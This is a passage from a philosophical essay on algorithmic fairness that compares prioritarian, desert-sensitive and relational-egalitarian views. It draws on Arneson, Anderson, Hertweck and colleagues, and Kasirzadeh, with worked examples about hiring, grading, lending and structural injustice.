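Arneson builds desert into the value of each gain. His view, which he calls responsibility-catering prioritarianism, adds to ordinary prioritarianism that a gain matters more the less responsible the recipient is for being badly off. He imagines a mountain rescue team that can save only one of three groups:

- schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard
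- experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route
- drunken tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings

The risks and the number of lives are the same in each case, and the park is about to close, so the decision cannot influence future visitors. Arneson thinks the climbers and the tourists still have weaker claims than the children.

An employer could weight gains in a similar way. If the unqualified applicant's 5 units are weighted at 70 per cent, they count as 3.5 and the qualified applicant gets the job. The score then no longer depends on utilities alone, since equal gains to two people with the same utility can be weighted differently. It also violates the symmetry axiom if that axiom applies to utilities. Heidari and colleagues keep the axiom because they account for desert earlier, when they calculate the benefits.

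Anderson warns that judging desert can itself be disrespectful. To decide whether a former soldier with lung cancer deserves treatment, officials would have to ask how hard he tried to stop smoking, what pressure he was under and how much cigarettes helped him in combat. She prefers to allocate organs by expected benefit, so on her view an alcoholic should get a liver if it would give him more years of life than it would give an innocent patient with hepatitis. Anderson, a relational egalitarian, is relying here on a measure of welfare, while a welfarist who includes desert would also consider what each patient deserves.

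She allows some judgements of responsibility. Her rescue team would save the children first, because adults have special duties to them, and would favour people who had followed the rules. But if there were enough rescuers, they should save everyone and fine the reckless afterwards. An employer can also give weight to qualifications without judging who is the better person, and checking whether an applicant can do a job is much less intrusive than judging how they have lived.

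### How deviations from justice are spread

Hertweck and colleagues try to combine a theory of just distribution, such as egalitarianism or maximin, with the usual concern about groups. The theory describes how benefits should be distributed among individuals. Real systems make mistakes, so some people get less than they should under the theory. According to Hertweck and colleagues, algorithmic fairness concerns whether these deviations affect some groups more than others.

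They therefore propose two tests. One measures how close the whole distribution is to the ideal, and the other checks for a pattern between groups. Suppose 100 students all deserve a B, but a biased teacher gives Bs to the 95 students in one group and Cs to the five in the other. The variance of the grades is only about 0.05 (counting a B as 3 and a C as 2), so the distribution looks almost perfectly equal even though every student in the small group has lost a full grade.

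A bank that tosses a coin for each loan has the opposite problem. Among people who would repay, only half get a loan, which is very unequal treatment of equally deserving people. But the outcome of the toss doesn't depend on anyone's group, so with enough applicants, approval rates will be similar across groups.

The group test adds something that a symmetric welfare function cannot. In another of their examples, two groups have similar talents and motivation, but group B is marginalised. The table gives hourly wages in euros.

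| Distribution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 30, 50 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Second | 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 30 |

Both distributions contain the same six wages, so the average, the minimum and leximin all rank them equally. Hertweck and colleagues think anyone who cares about both the worst off and structural injustice should prefer the first, because in the second all the lowest wages go to group B. They suggest comparing the worst-off 5 per cent of each group, which is less sensitive to a single outlier than comparing the worst-off person.

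The two tests can conflict. Suppose the worst-off members of the two groups each have a utility of 10 under one rule, but 12 and 20 under another. The group test favours the first rule, although the worst off in both groups would be better off under the second. Hertweck and colleagues regard this trade-off as a moral question. One option they mention is to choose the most just rule among those that pass the group test, which here would mean levelling down. Another is to require only a minimum utility for the worst off in each group, which the second rule would meet if the minimum were 12 or less.

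Their approach still does not address the racist employer whose rejected applicants all find equally good jobs. Everyone has a utility of 1, so the distribution is perfectly equal and their procedure requires no further test. They deliberately set aside procedural fairness, which includes how and why a firm reaches its decisions.

### Injustice in social structures

Other critics locate the injustice in the society around the algorithm. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. As Hertweck and colleagues summarise it, Kasirzadeh argues that fairness criteria reduce fairness to a single metric and leave out "power structures and social dynamics". They strongly agree, and warn against treating a satisfied criterion as proof of justice. They use "structural injustice" more narrowly, to cover only what the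 data from a decision-making system can show.

A welfare score can also miss an imbalance of power that has not yet caused harm. Suppose two delivery companies pay couriers the same and use the same software to dismiss them, with the same results. Only one company lets couriers appeal a dismissal to a person who has to give reasons. If the software never makes a mistake, no appeal succeeds, and the couriers may be equally well off at both companies. Anderson would still see a difference, because on her view people who live at the mercy of someone else's will are not free. In practice, software makes mistakes and couriers worry about them, so an accurate measure of welfare would usually favour the right to appeal too.

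Part of the structural objection concerns which options a designer considers. An employer that compares ten ways of ranking applicants may never ask whether the job's requirements exclude disabled people unnecessarily. Anderson points out that disabled people have campaigned for accessible public spaces and workplaces, which redistributing money alone cannot provide. But a welfare function can rank an accessible workplace against an inaccessible one once someone includes both among the options. The problem in this case is that the list of options is too short, and using parity criteria instead would not fix that.

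Relational equality also leaves open some questions that welfare functions can answer. Arneson considers a tax that sets the interests of people just above democratic equality's threshold against those of people far above it. On his reading, democratic equality gives no reason to favour either group, whereas prioritarianism favours the worse off. He adds that some people are so severely disabled that no amount of money, or only an enormous amount, could bring them up to the threshold, so society has to weigh costs and benefits.

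Anderson replies that her concern with equality extends above the threshold. It gives her a reason to limit great wealth when rich people can use it to buy political influence, and she holds that a fair tax should place roughly equal burdens on people relative to their prosperity. She also accepts that very costly cases may require compromises, as long as a society can justify them to everyone, especially those they leave worst off. This condition helps a society choose a compromise, but it doesn't settle how much one person's gain should count against another's. A lender with 60 loans for 100 applicants can treat them all with respect, give each one honest reasons and still need a way to compare what the loans would do for them.
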